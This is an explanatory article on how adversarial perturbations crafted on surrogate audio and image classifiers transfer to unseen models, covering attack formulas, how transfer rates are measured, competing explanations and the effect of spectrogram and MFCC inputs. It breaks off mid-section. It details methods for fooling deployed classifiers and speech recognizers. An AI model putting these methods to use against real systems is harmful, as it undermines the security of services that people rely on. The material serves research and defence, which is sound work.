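# Transfer of adversarial examples between audio classifiers, and why attacking several surrogate models strengthens it

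## Adversarial sounds, surrogate models and how transfer is measured

An audio classifier is a program that assigns a label to a recording, such as the instrument playing, the person speaking, or the kind of ship whose engine was recorded by an underwater microphone. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An adversarial example is a recording altered slightly, usually by adding faint, carefully computed noise, so that the classifier mislabels it while a human listener still hears the original sound.

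Computing that noise normally requires full access to the network. But some adversarial examples made on one classifier also fool others that the attacker never had access to, which researchers call transfer, or transferability. Transfer matters for security because keeping a model's weights secret does not guarantee that the model is safe from attack. It is also a scientific puzzle, since separately trained networks have no obvious reason to share their mistakes. Most of the research is on image classifiers, and work on sound has largely borrowed its methods from that research.

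### From waveform to label

A one-second recording of a cello, sampled at 32 kHz, is a list of 32,000 numbers between −1 and 1 that trace the air pressure at the microphone. This list is the waveform. A waveform model takes the list directly as input, while a spectrogram model takes a picture computed from it, with time along one axis and frequency along the other.

To make the picture, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency in each window, using the short-time Fourier transform. It then pools the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which roughly matches the spacing of human hearing, with narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies. Finally, it takes the logarithm of the energies to compress the gap between loud and soft. In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*,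 Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues used windows of 1,024 samples, starting a new one every 512 samples, and 64 mel bands for several of their models. These settings turn the second of cello into a grid 64 bands high and about 61 windows wide, which reduces 32,000 numbers to about 3,900.

Either kind of model passes its input through many layers of arithmetic and produces logits, which are raw scores for each label it can assign. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose a toy classifier with three labels gives our recording a logit of 4 for "cello", 3 for "clarinet" and 0 for "bus". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, so the classifier outputs "cello". To change that output, an attacker has to overcome the one-point lead that the "cello" logit has over the "clarinet"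 logit.

An attack uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training measures the error with a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and works out how each weight should change to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and works out how each input sample should change to raise the loss. If the model takes a spectrogram, the calculation has to pass back through the spectrogram to the waveform. Tian, Long and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* that the conversion is differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient back to the individual samples. An attacker who has the weights can then tell, for each of the 32,000 samples, whether nudging it up or down raises the loss.

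### Perturbations, surrogates and targets

Here x is the clean sound and δ is the perturbation, the list of small numbers that the attack adds to x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one sample may change. Some attacks instead limit the perturbation's total energy, or minimize it while still changing the label.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier has to give the label the attacker chose in advance. If that label is "bus", an attack that gets a cello recording classified as "clarinet" has failed.

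The surrogate model is the one on which the attacker computes δ (older papers call it the "source" or "substitute"). The target model, or "victim", is the one δ is meant to fool. "Targeted" refers only to the label, so an untargeted attack still has a target model. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) set out the usual rules of a transfer attack in *Defense That Attacks*. The attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients of one or more surrogates, but not the weights or gradients of the target, and sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation. In a query-based attack, by contrast, the attacker submits many trial inputs to the target and adjusts the noise according to its outputs.

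An ensemble attack is computed on several surrogate models together. Some of the models it fools will be those surrogates, so transfer can only be measured on a held-out target, a model that was not used to compute the attack.

### Early evidence

The discovery came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for very small changes that would make a network mislabel a picture, and found one for every picture on every network they studied. To test whether such changes exploit accidents of a single training run, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two small networks of different sizes on the first half and a third on the second.

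Perturbations that always fooled one of the two networks trained on the first half of the data also fooled the other 26.2% of the time, and fooled the network trained on the second half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength gave error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%, close to the networks' error rates on clean digits. The perturbations therefore transferred to a model trained on none of the same data, though only weakly at this strength.

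A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and that this also explains why adversarial examples transfer between architectures and training sets. They used this account to develop a fast way of making adversarial examples, and most attacks in use today derive from it.

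Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then showed that transfer is not peculiar to neural networks. They trained five kinds of classifier on the same digits, including logistic regression, support vector machines and decision trees. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models trained on different data, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Transfer from one kind of classifier to another ranged from near-total to almost none. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, while the neural network misclassified as few as 0.82% of those made for another technique. The perturbations were large, however. The gradient attack in the within-technique tests used a perturbation of 0.3 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

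The same paper considered an attacker who has no surrogate but can train one by sending inputs to the target and learning from the labels it returns. With 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues reached misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on two commercially hosted classifiers. Because they used those queries to build the surrogate, the results do not show what an attacker could achieve without any contact with the target.

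### The iterative attack and its momentum version

The fast method of 2014 takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f is the surrogate, y the correct label and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L is a list of slopes, one per audio sample, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. If the loss is linear and the limit on changes applies to each sample separately, the signs alone are enough to find the change that increases the loss most. The increase is the sum of each slope times the change in its sample, and every term is largest when the sample changes by the full limit in the direction of its slope.

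Real losses bend. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The index t counts the steps, up to a total of T, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any sample that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value, and it also keeps the sound between −1 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and other papers call it I-FGSM or projected gradient descent. Tian and colleagues used ε = 0.01, α = 0.002 and T = 10 in their audio experiments, so a sample whose slope keeps its sign reaches the limit after five steps, and the projection holds it there for the remaining five. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, which lowers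 the loss for that label.

These formulas don't include the target model, so taking more steps fits δ more closely to the surrogate and can make it transfer less well. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single step computed on the network Inception v3 fooled that network on 72.3% of images and a held-out network, Inception v4, on 28.2%. With ten steps, the figures were 100% and 22.8%. They suggest that the iterative attack overfits to peculiarities of the surrogate's loss that other networks don't share.

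Their remedy was to give the attack a memory:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ]

The quantity g is a running total of past gradients and starts at zero. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes. Dividing by this sum puts every step on the same scale, since gradients vary considerably in size between iterations. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the attack is the same as the basic one, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues found the best results on held-out networks with μ near 1. In the same test as before, the momentum attack still fooled Inception v3 every time and raised the success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. Tian and colleagues use the momentum attack on waveforms with the same μ.

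### What a transfer rate counts

These percentages look alike but measure different things. Suppose a team uses a surrogate to compute perturbations for 1,000 clips, then tests the perturbed clips on a held-out target. The target classifies 850 of the clean clips correctly. Among those 850, the perturbed versions of 600 fool the surrogate, and 150 of those 600 also fool the target. Another 20 fool the target but not the surrogate. The target still misclassifies the 150 clips it got wrong when they were clean, but it gives 60 of them a new wrong label. The team could defensibly report these results in at least four ways.

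| What counts as a success | Out of which clips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| any wrong label | all 1,000 | 32% |
| any change of label | all 1,000 | 23% |
| a wrong label where the target was right before | the 850 it had right | 20% |
| a wrong label where the target was right before | the 600 that also fooled the surrogate | 25% |

The 20% figure is the transfer rate in the strict sense, meaning the share of adversarial examples that fool a held-out target, counting only sounds the target classified correctly before they were altered.

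*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, measures success as the share of all inputs that the target labels wrongly. This formula is simple, but it credits the attack with the target's own mistakes. In the example, a silent perturbation would score 15%. The formal definition in Papernot and colleagues counts changed predictions regardless of the true label, so a perturbation that happens to correct a mistake also counts as a success.

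Subramanian and colleagues count only clips that fooled the surrogate and whose originals the target classified correctly. This narrower measure shows how often attacks that succeed on the surrogate also succeed on the target, but it doesn't penalize an attack for failing on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues used a similar denominator to measure how many adversarial images stop working after someone prints and photographs them.

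A common solution is to test only on inputs that every model in the study labels correctly, which removes most of the disagreement between definitions. Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 such images, and Tian and colleagues chose 1,000 such clips per dataset. These inputs are easy cases, so using them probably lowers the measured transfer rates a little. In the data of Subramanian and colleagues, the target had, on average, been less confident before the attack about the clips that transferred.

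Some papers instead report the target's accuracy on adversarial examples, where lower accuracy means stronger transfer. Awad and colleagues, who tested images, report an average accuracy of 32.88% when both surrogates and targets were ordinarily trained. That is an error rate of about 67%, but it includes images the targets would have misclassified anyway. For targeted attacks, success can mean any wrong label from the target or only the label the attacker wanted, and the second rate is never higher than the first.

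Averages can also mislead, because many include the attack's score on the surrogate itself, which is usually near 100%. Wang and colleagues make their adversarial images on a network called ResNet-50 and average over thirteen models and defences, including ResNet-50. The basic iterative attack averages 27.7% with ResNet-50 included and 21.7% without it. The one-step attack only falls from 30.3% to 28.7%, because it isn't very good at fooling the surrogate. Including ResNet-50 therefore shrinks the one-step attack's lead from seven points to less than three.

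Audio papers also include surrogates when averaging success rates across target models. Tian and colleagues ran a momentum attack on two surrogates at once, one waveform model and one spectrogram model, and report average attack success rates of 46.0% on six waveform models and 41.8% on six spectrogram models. Each group of six includes one of the surrogates. Without them, the averages are 36.0% and 35.4%. Including a surrogate inflates the average less when there are more targets, so averages from small and large studies are hard to compare even when both use the same attack.

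### How loud the perturbation is

A transfer rate also means little unless the noise level is reported with it. Szegedy and colleagues scaled up the perturbations from their split-data experiment from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, without changing their direction. For a sound, that would be an increase of a little over 4 decibels. The sibling network's error rose from 26.2% to 98%, and the error of the network trained on the other half of the data rose from 5.9% to 43%. Random noise at the higher level still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits, so both the direction and the size of the perturbations mattered. Tian and colleagues likewise found higher success on both waveform and spectrogram models as they raised ε from 0.005 to 0.025.

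For sound, ε is an awkward measure of volume because it ignores how loud the recording is. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) takes that into account:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of x / RMS of δ), in decibels

The standard measure of a signal's level is its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared sample. If ε is 0.01 and the attack changes every sample by the full amount, the perturbation has an RMS of 0.01. In a clip with an RMS of 0.1, the signal is ten times stronger than the perturbation, and the SNR is 20 dB. In a quiet clip with an RMS of 0.02, it is twice as strong, and the SNR is 6 dB. A listener may notice a faint hiss or nothing at all in the first clip, but will hear noise in the second.

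Ordinary noise at 20 dB can also make a classifier err. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of five sound classifiers, recorded a success rate of 21.14% for plain white noise at that level, against 31.14% for the one-step gradient attack. A transfer rate of 20% at 20 dB, reported without a random-noise baseline, might therefore have very little to do with the surrogate.

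Because ε only caps the change to each sample, two attacks with the same ε can also differ in loudness. Over ten steps of 0.001, a sample that moves up eight times and down twice ends 0.006 from where it began, while one that moves up every time ends 0.01 away. If the whole clip behaved like that, the steadier attack's perturbation would be 4.4 dB louder, about the same boost that Szegedy and colleagues gave their digits. Momentum makes steps steadier, and Dong and colleagues mention the larger overall perturbation as a possible reason for its success. Some of the gain from 22.8% to 48.8% may come from the louder perturbation, and a comparison at equal SNR would show how much.

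SNR can also mislead, because it averages over the clip. A one-second clip with a quarter of a second of drumming at an RMS of 0.2, followed by silence, has an overall RMS of 0.1. With ε = 0.01, its SNR is 20 dB, the same as the steady clip's, but the perturbation is the only sound for three quarters of a second.

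## Why a perturbation made for one model fools another

The attack formulas don't include the target model, so a perturbation that fools it must exploit something the target and the surrogate share. Researchers have looked for this in the models' gradients, in the regions where both models make mistakes, and in the patterns both learn from similar data. These accounts overlap, since models that learned the same patterns should also have similar gradients. Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from experiments on images.

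### How much agreement transfer needs

Let g now be the target's gradient at the clean sound. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so a perturbation δ changes it by about

ΔL ≈ δ · g = δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ_d g_d

where d is the number of samples. This sum equals ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · c. The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares, and c is the cosine of the angle between δ and g. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

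The one-step attack sets every entry of δ to +ε or −ε, following the signs of the surrogate's slopes. The length of δ is therefore ε√d, and

ΔL ≈ ε · √d · ‖g‖ · c

The surrogate affects the result only through c. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the terms of the sum mostly cancel. The total then has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖, which is the typical effect of random noise of the same size. The transferred perturbation's effect is c√d times as large.

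For one second of sound at 22,050 samples per second, √d is about 148. Even a cosine of 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, then gives the perturbation 7.4 times the effect of noise, so near-zero cosines between audio models don't rule out transfer. On a digit image of 784 pixels, the same cosine would give a factor of only 1.4. The advantage grows with the length of the clip only if the cosine holds steady, which the derivation doesn't guarantee.

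A transferred perturbation can move the target's output more than random noise of the same size does and still leave the label unchanged. The same arithmetic applies to the gap between two logits. Suppose the target scores our cello recording one point higher for "cello" than for "clarinet", and the cosine is 0.05. If noise of this size typically moves the gap by 0.15, the transferred perturbation narrows it by 1.1 and the label changes. If noise typically moves the gap by only 0.05, the perturbation narrows it by 0.37 and the target still outputs "cello".

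A direct attack on the target would have a much larger effect. If the slopes in g follow a bell curve, the vector of their signs has a cosine of about 0.8 with g, which gives 118 times the effect of noise. At a cosine of 0.05, the transferred perturbation has about a sixteenth of the direct attack's effect. These figures assume the loss changes linearly over the whole distance, which becomes less accurate as ε grows.

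### Testing the gradient account

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives this account for several kinds of budget. When the budget limits the total length of the perturbation, the best one-step attack follows the surrogate's gradient instead of its signs. The cosine c is then the cosine between the two models' gradients, called the gradient alignment. To first order, it equals the fraction of a direct attack's damage that the transferred attack achieves.

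One study tested whether gradient alignment predicts transfer, using classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. The target and surrogate models trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker sent the target no queries. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the error rate of a direct attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. The correlation also held for Android malware classifiers, whose inputs are 5,000 yes-or-no features.

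The formula also explains why transfer between two models can be stronger in one direction than the other. The cosine is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but ‖g‖ is the size of the target's gradient, so a target with larger gradients is easier to fool from any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that models with weak regularization, the penalty that keeps a model simple during training, had larger gradients and were easier to fool than strongly regularized models of the same type.

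Research on speech recognition supports the gradient account in audio. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) used the same expansion to study public speech recognizers that organizations fine-tune on their own data and then keep private. They computed perturbations on public models such as Whisper, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and fed the perturbed speech to versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

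A fine-tuned model starts from the public model's weights, so their gradients should remain similar. Nafez and colleagues trained the private models to react less to perturbations computed on the public one and added two other measures, and the error rate under attack fell to 27.8%. This fits the gradient explanation, since the training is meant to reduce the product of the private model's gradient and the public model's attack direction. But it isn't a clean test, because training on a particular kind of perturbation would probably help against it even if gradient alignment had nothing to do with transfer.

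### Overlapping regions of error

If a small cosine is enough, many different perturbations should work. The squared cosines between g and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most one, so at most 1/c² of those directions can have a cosine of c or more. For a cosine of 0.05, up to 400 perpendicular directions can raise the loss by the same amount.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues used this fact in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) to measure the size of the region of successful perturbations. For each handwritten digit, they built a set of perpendicular perturbations around the surrogate's gradient and counted how many fooled the surrogate and how many of those also fooled a second network. They also tested random combinations of the successful directions to check that the space between them was adversarial too.

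| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The two fully connected networks share a space of about 25 dimensions in which almost any perturbation fools both. The convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, share far fewer such dimensions. The perturbations were also strong, since a length of 5 spread over 784 pixels is an RMS change of 0.18 per pixel, nearly twice the larger of the two levels that Szegedy and colleagues used on the same digits.

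To find out why the regions overlap, Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance from each digit to the decision boundary, the surface where a model's label changes. When they attacked a neural network along its own gradient, that distance averaged 1.64, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation that goes well past the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's too. This helps explain why louder perturbations transfer better, and why an attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate may not transfer. The pattern was weaker when the surrogate was a support vector machine, whose boundary was much further from the other models' boundaries in the direction of attack.

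Other researchers objected to explaining transfer by similarity between models, because similarity is symmetric, while transfer rates often change when the surrogate and target swap roles. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, answer that transfer depends only on where the target's boundary lies relative to a particular clean input and its altered version. This is true, but it nearly restates the definition of transfer and doesn't explain why separately trained models end up with nearby boundaries.

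Their experiment is more informative. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture and on the same digits, so only the random starting weights differed. They then made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits and recorded the share of targets each version fooled. Among versions of the same digit, this share had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all versions of all digits. The choice of digit therefore mattered much more than the choice of perturbation. The attack places its examples just past the surrogate's boundary, so whether they fool a target is especially sensitive to where the target's boundary lies. The link Subramanian and colleagues found between transfer and the target's confidence suggests that the choice of clip matters in audio too.

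### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the resemblance between models' gradients and boundaries to the data. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning it helps predict the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every input.

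The important features for transfer are those that are useful but not robust. As a hypothetical example, most recordings of buses might happen to contain a faint hum at one frequency. The hum predicts the label, but a perturbation too quiet to notice could erase it or add it to a recording of a cello. Ordinary training rewards a model for using the hum whether or not a listener can hear it. Two models trained on similar recordings may both learn to rely on it, and a perturbation that adds the hum would then fool both.

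Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They perturbed each training picture until an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen wrong label.
2. They relabelled the picture with that wrong label, so that a person would see, for instance, a dog labelled "cat".
3. They trained a new network on nothing but these relabelled pictures.
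4. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

When the wrong labels were random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Visible features could explain a little of this accuracy. A stricter version of the experiment rules this out by always giving the same class the same wrong label, so that every dog is labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats. The network trained on these labels still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of real photographs.

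To connect this to transfer, they made a relabelled training set using a ResNet-50 network and trained five other architectures on it. The architectures that learned the most from this set were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, but the result matched a specific prediction.

Tramèr and colleagues showed more simply, without using a surrogate, that shared directions can come from the data. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in MNIST and shifted each digit along the difference between the two averages. This reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

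The closest evidence from audio is indirect. In *Time Shuffle* (2026), Deng, Ye and colleagues cut spoken commands into three pieces and rearranged them at random. Three keyword spotters, which recognize a small set of spoken words, kept between 92% and 98% of their original accuracy. Evidently all three rely on short local cues, and a command has more than one cue that is enough to identify it. Deng and colleagues then added gradients from shuffled copies to a single-surrogate attack, so that the perturbation would target these cues instead of the order of the original clip. They report that the stronger version, which shuffles sound within each phoneme, improves transfer by about 6.3% in keyword spotting, 14.7% in speaker verification and 23% in speech recognition.

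Shared reliance on local cues makes the feature account more plausible for sound, but it doesn't show that the cues are fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The relabelling experiment would test this directly on audio, and would need only a labelled sound collection and an ordinary classifier.

### When accurate models do not share weaknesses

If the feature account is right, an adversarial example made for one accurate model shouldn't fool another that relies on different features. Tramèr and colleagues built such a pair by training a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

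Then they altered two pixels near the centre of every image. In 3s the two pixels had opposite signs, and in 7s they had the same sign. The sign of their product identifies the digit, but neither pixel does so alone, so the linear model can't use this pattern. The quadratic model learned to use it. After retraining, an ordinary gradient attack still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. Only a combination of the two perturbations fooled both.

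This example is artificial, but it shows that two accurate and vulnerable models need not be vulnerable to the same perturbations. It also qualifies the feature account, since two models can learn different fragile features from the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes a related objection using real images. The fragile features that support good accuracy in ordinary supervised training were hardly usable for models trained by self-supervised methods, which learn without labels. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between the two kinds of training. So the features that models share depend on how they are trained as well as on the data.

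Preetum Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas and colleagues cite, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and from which a new model cannot learn to classify real images. Some perturbations apparently exploit only quirks of one network.

Transfer can also fail in audio. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested perturbations hidden beneath audible sounds on networks that remove noise from speech. The perturbations almost never transferred between architectures, and they didn't transfer between three released versions of the same network, Demucs. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which audible perturbations did transfer. One possible reason, based on the boundary measurements, is that a perturbation can't be made stronger than the surrogate requires and still stay hidden. The result may not apply to classifiers, because denoisers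 output a waveform rather than a label.

*SoundBreak* (2026) attacked the audio encoders inside models that process sound, video and text together. An encoder turns a recording into a list of numbers that the rest of the model uses, and the attack tried to change the direction of that list, as measured by cosine similarity. Similarity fell to 0.50 on the encoder used for the attack, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 on the encoders of two other models, and to 0.62 on PANN, a sound-classification network. The paper treats this as a failure to transfer, but if random noise of the same strength leaves the similarity near 1, then 0.62 is a considerable effect on a network that wasn't used to make the attack.

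### Smooth surrogates

Perturbations often transfer best from the surrogate that is hardest to fool. Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each type of classifier, mostly by changing the strength of regularization. On average, perturbations computed on the simpler versions, which were harder to fool, caused more errors in other models. This was still true when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of their training images.

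One possible explanation for why perturbations made on simpler surrogates transfer better is that a simpler model's loss changes less from one training set to another. A complex model's loss has many local maxima, and an attack can climb toward one that exists only because of the particular examples in the training set. A simpler model's loss has fewer, so the attack has to follow a slope that is more likely to exist in other models too. The overfitting that Dong and colleagues measured with extra attack steps may have the same cause.

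Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, measure smoothness more precisely, using the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at each input. This eigenvalue is the loss's greatest upward curvature in any direction. A smaller value means the gradient changes less as the attack moves away from the clean input. They prove a lower bound on transfer that rises as the surrogate gets smoother and as its gradients become more similar to the target's.

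Their starting point was a puzzle about adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Surrogates trained with small perturbations produced more transferable attacks than ordinary ones, but training with large perturbations undid the benefit. Zhang and colleagues explain the smoothing with a short calculation. At the bottom of a dip in the loss, the slope is zero, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

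½ · σ · ε²

where σ is the sharpest bend. Training to keep this increase small therefore flattens the loss. In their measurements, most of the flattening came at small values of ε. Meanwhile, the cosine between surrogate and target gradients kept falling as ε grew. Beyond a certain point, the surrogate got hardly any smoother but continued to lose alignment.

One study compared many ways of training a surrogate, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. Each result came from three training runs. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over four held-out networks, for untargeted attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

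| How the surrogate was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 81% | 27% |
| strong CutMix (patches of one picture pasted into another) | 19% | 8% |
| adversarial training | 87% | 58% |
| penalty on how fast the logits change with the input | 94% | 70% |
| sharpness-aware minimization | 97% | 52% |
| sharpness-aware minimization plus the logit penalty | 98% | 77% |

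Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights where the training loss stays low even if they shift slightly. It made surrogates less smooth than the logit penalty did but kept their gradients closer to those of the targets. Attacks made on these surrogates transferred better than those made with the penalty on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNette, so neither smoothness nor gradient similarity alone determines how well attacks transfer. Combining the two methods worked best on both datasets. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination raised the average success rate from 46% to 87%.

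The CutMix result shows that picking a surrogate by its accuracy is risky, because the training methods that gave the most accurate surrogates gave some of the worst transfer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that altering the training pictures shifts the surrogate's data away from the data the targets learned from, which reduces gradient alignment, and that adversarial training has the same side effect. All four kinds of alteration they tested lowered alignment, but the proposed cause remains a hypothesis.

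### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad and colleagues studied adversarial training on a larger scale, also with images. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and paired each with an ordinary version. They then tested transfer from four small surrogate architectures to eight larger targets, using both versions of each. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels out of 255, using a momentum attack that replaces the plain gradient with the average gradient along a path from a black image to the picture. Each figure below is the targets' average accuracy across 32 surrogate-target pairs, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

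| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The adversarially trained surrogates gained only about six points against ordinary targets, but 35 against targets that had also had adversarial training. Each column uses the same targets, so mistakes on clean pictures can't explain the difference within it. The advantage also appeared across architectures, when convolutional networks attacked transformers and vice versa.

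Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to robust features that adversarially trained models share. This can probably be reconciled with the explanation of transfer by fragile features, because an attack on a surrogate without fragile features has to alter more robust ones, and a perturbation of 16 levels is large enough to do so. The hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues would explain the uneven gains, since the training data of two adversarially trained models has shifted in a similar way, which may make their gradients better aligned.

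The closest audio test comes from Nafez and colleagues, again in speech recognition. They trained private models to resist perturbations computed on the public model, then gave the attacker a surrogate built from the same public model with the same defence but different data. Perturbations from this surrogate still transferred effectively to the defended models, until a further training step reduced the damage. This agrees with the image result that adversarially trained models are vulnerable to each other. They didn't test whether such a surrogate would also be better against ordinary audio classifiers. Against ordinary image classifiers, the gain was much smaller.

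## How the input representation limits transfer

The image classifiers in the experiments above receive pixels, so a perturbation reaches the surrogate and the target in the same form. Audio classifiers often convert the waveform first, and different conversions discard different parts of the sound. A perturbation made for one model can transfer only if the other model's conversion preserves some of it.

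### Fourier, mel, cepstral and wavelet inputs

For each window of the waveform, the short-time Fourier transform computes one number per frequency:

Xₖ = Σₙ wₙ · xₙ · e^(−2πikn/N)

Here N is the number of samples in the window, k indexes the frequencies, and the weights wₙ fade the window out at both ends. Each Xₖ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of that frequency and whose phase gives the point in the cycle where the wave begins. A window of 1,024 samples yields 513 frequencies. Spectrogram models usually receive the magnitudes without the phases.

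Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) are computed from the log-mel spectrogram. The program treats the log energies in each window as a curve from the lowest band to the highest, and describes it as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to rapid. The model receives only the coefficients for the slowest few waves, which capture the broad shape of the spectrum. The discarded coefficients hold the fine differences between neighbouring bands. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022), in *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, tested keeping 13, 20 and 40 coefficients per window.

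A wavelet transform compares the sound with stretched and squeezed copies of one short wave, called the mother function. Stretched copies detect low frequencies over a long span of time, and squeezed copies detect high frequencies within a short one. The result is again a picture of time against frequency, but it resolves time more finely at high frequencies and frequency more finely at low ones.

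### How gradients get back to the waveform

Each of these steps has a derivative, except at isolated points such as a band with no energy at all. For a mel band whose energy E is the weighted sum of its squared magnitudes, the slope with respect to sample n is

∂ log E / ∂xₙ = (2wₙ / E) · Σₖ hₖ · |Xₖ| · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

where φₖ is the phase of Xₖ and hₖ is the weight that the band gives to frequency k. The attack multiplies this slope by the slope of the model's loss with respect to the band, then adds up the results over all bands and over every window that contains the sample.

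The cosines in the formula have the same frequencies and phases as the waves in the recording, so the attack changes a band by adding or subtracting a faint copy of the band's own sound. Dividing by E makes quiet bands easier to change, since the slope is ten times larger if all the magnitudes in a band are ten times smaller.

A magnitude spectrogram hides changes in phase. For example, adding a copy of a steady tone at a tenth of its amplitude has different effects depending on the copy's timing. If the copy is in step with the tone, the amplitude rises by 10%, or 0.83 dB. If the copy lags by a quarter of a cycle, the tone is slightly delayed and its amplitude rises by only 0.5%, or 0.04 dB. Both copies are equally loud, and a waveform model may react to either, but the second hardly changes a spectrogram model's input. Perturbations made on waveform models may therefore be less effective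 on spectrogram models, because part of the perturbation budget was used to change the phase.

MFCCs discard more information than log-mel energies do. With 64 mel bands and 20 coefficients, the log energies in each window can change in 64 independent directions, 44 of which don't change the coefficients. If a perturbation made on a log-mel model were spread evenly over all 64, an MFCC model with the same bands would receive only 31% of its squared length. Less should be lost in transfer from an MFCC model to a log-mel model, since the log-mel model receives everything that the MFCC model does.

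### Spectrograms that match no sound

An attacker who backpropagates the gradient all the way to the audio input always produces a waveform. Some researchers instead alter the spectrogram, which they must then convert to sound before it can be input to a waveform model. This conversion can fail because many altered spectrograms don't correspond to any sound.

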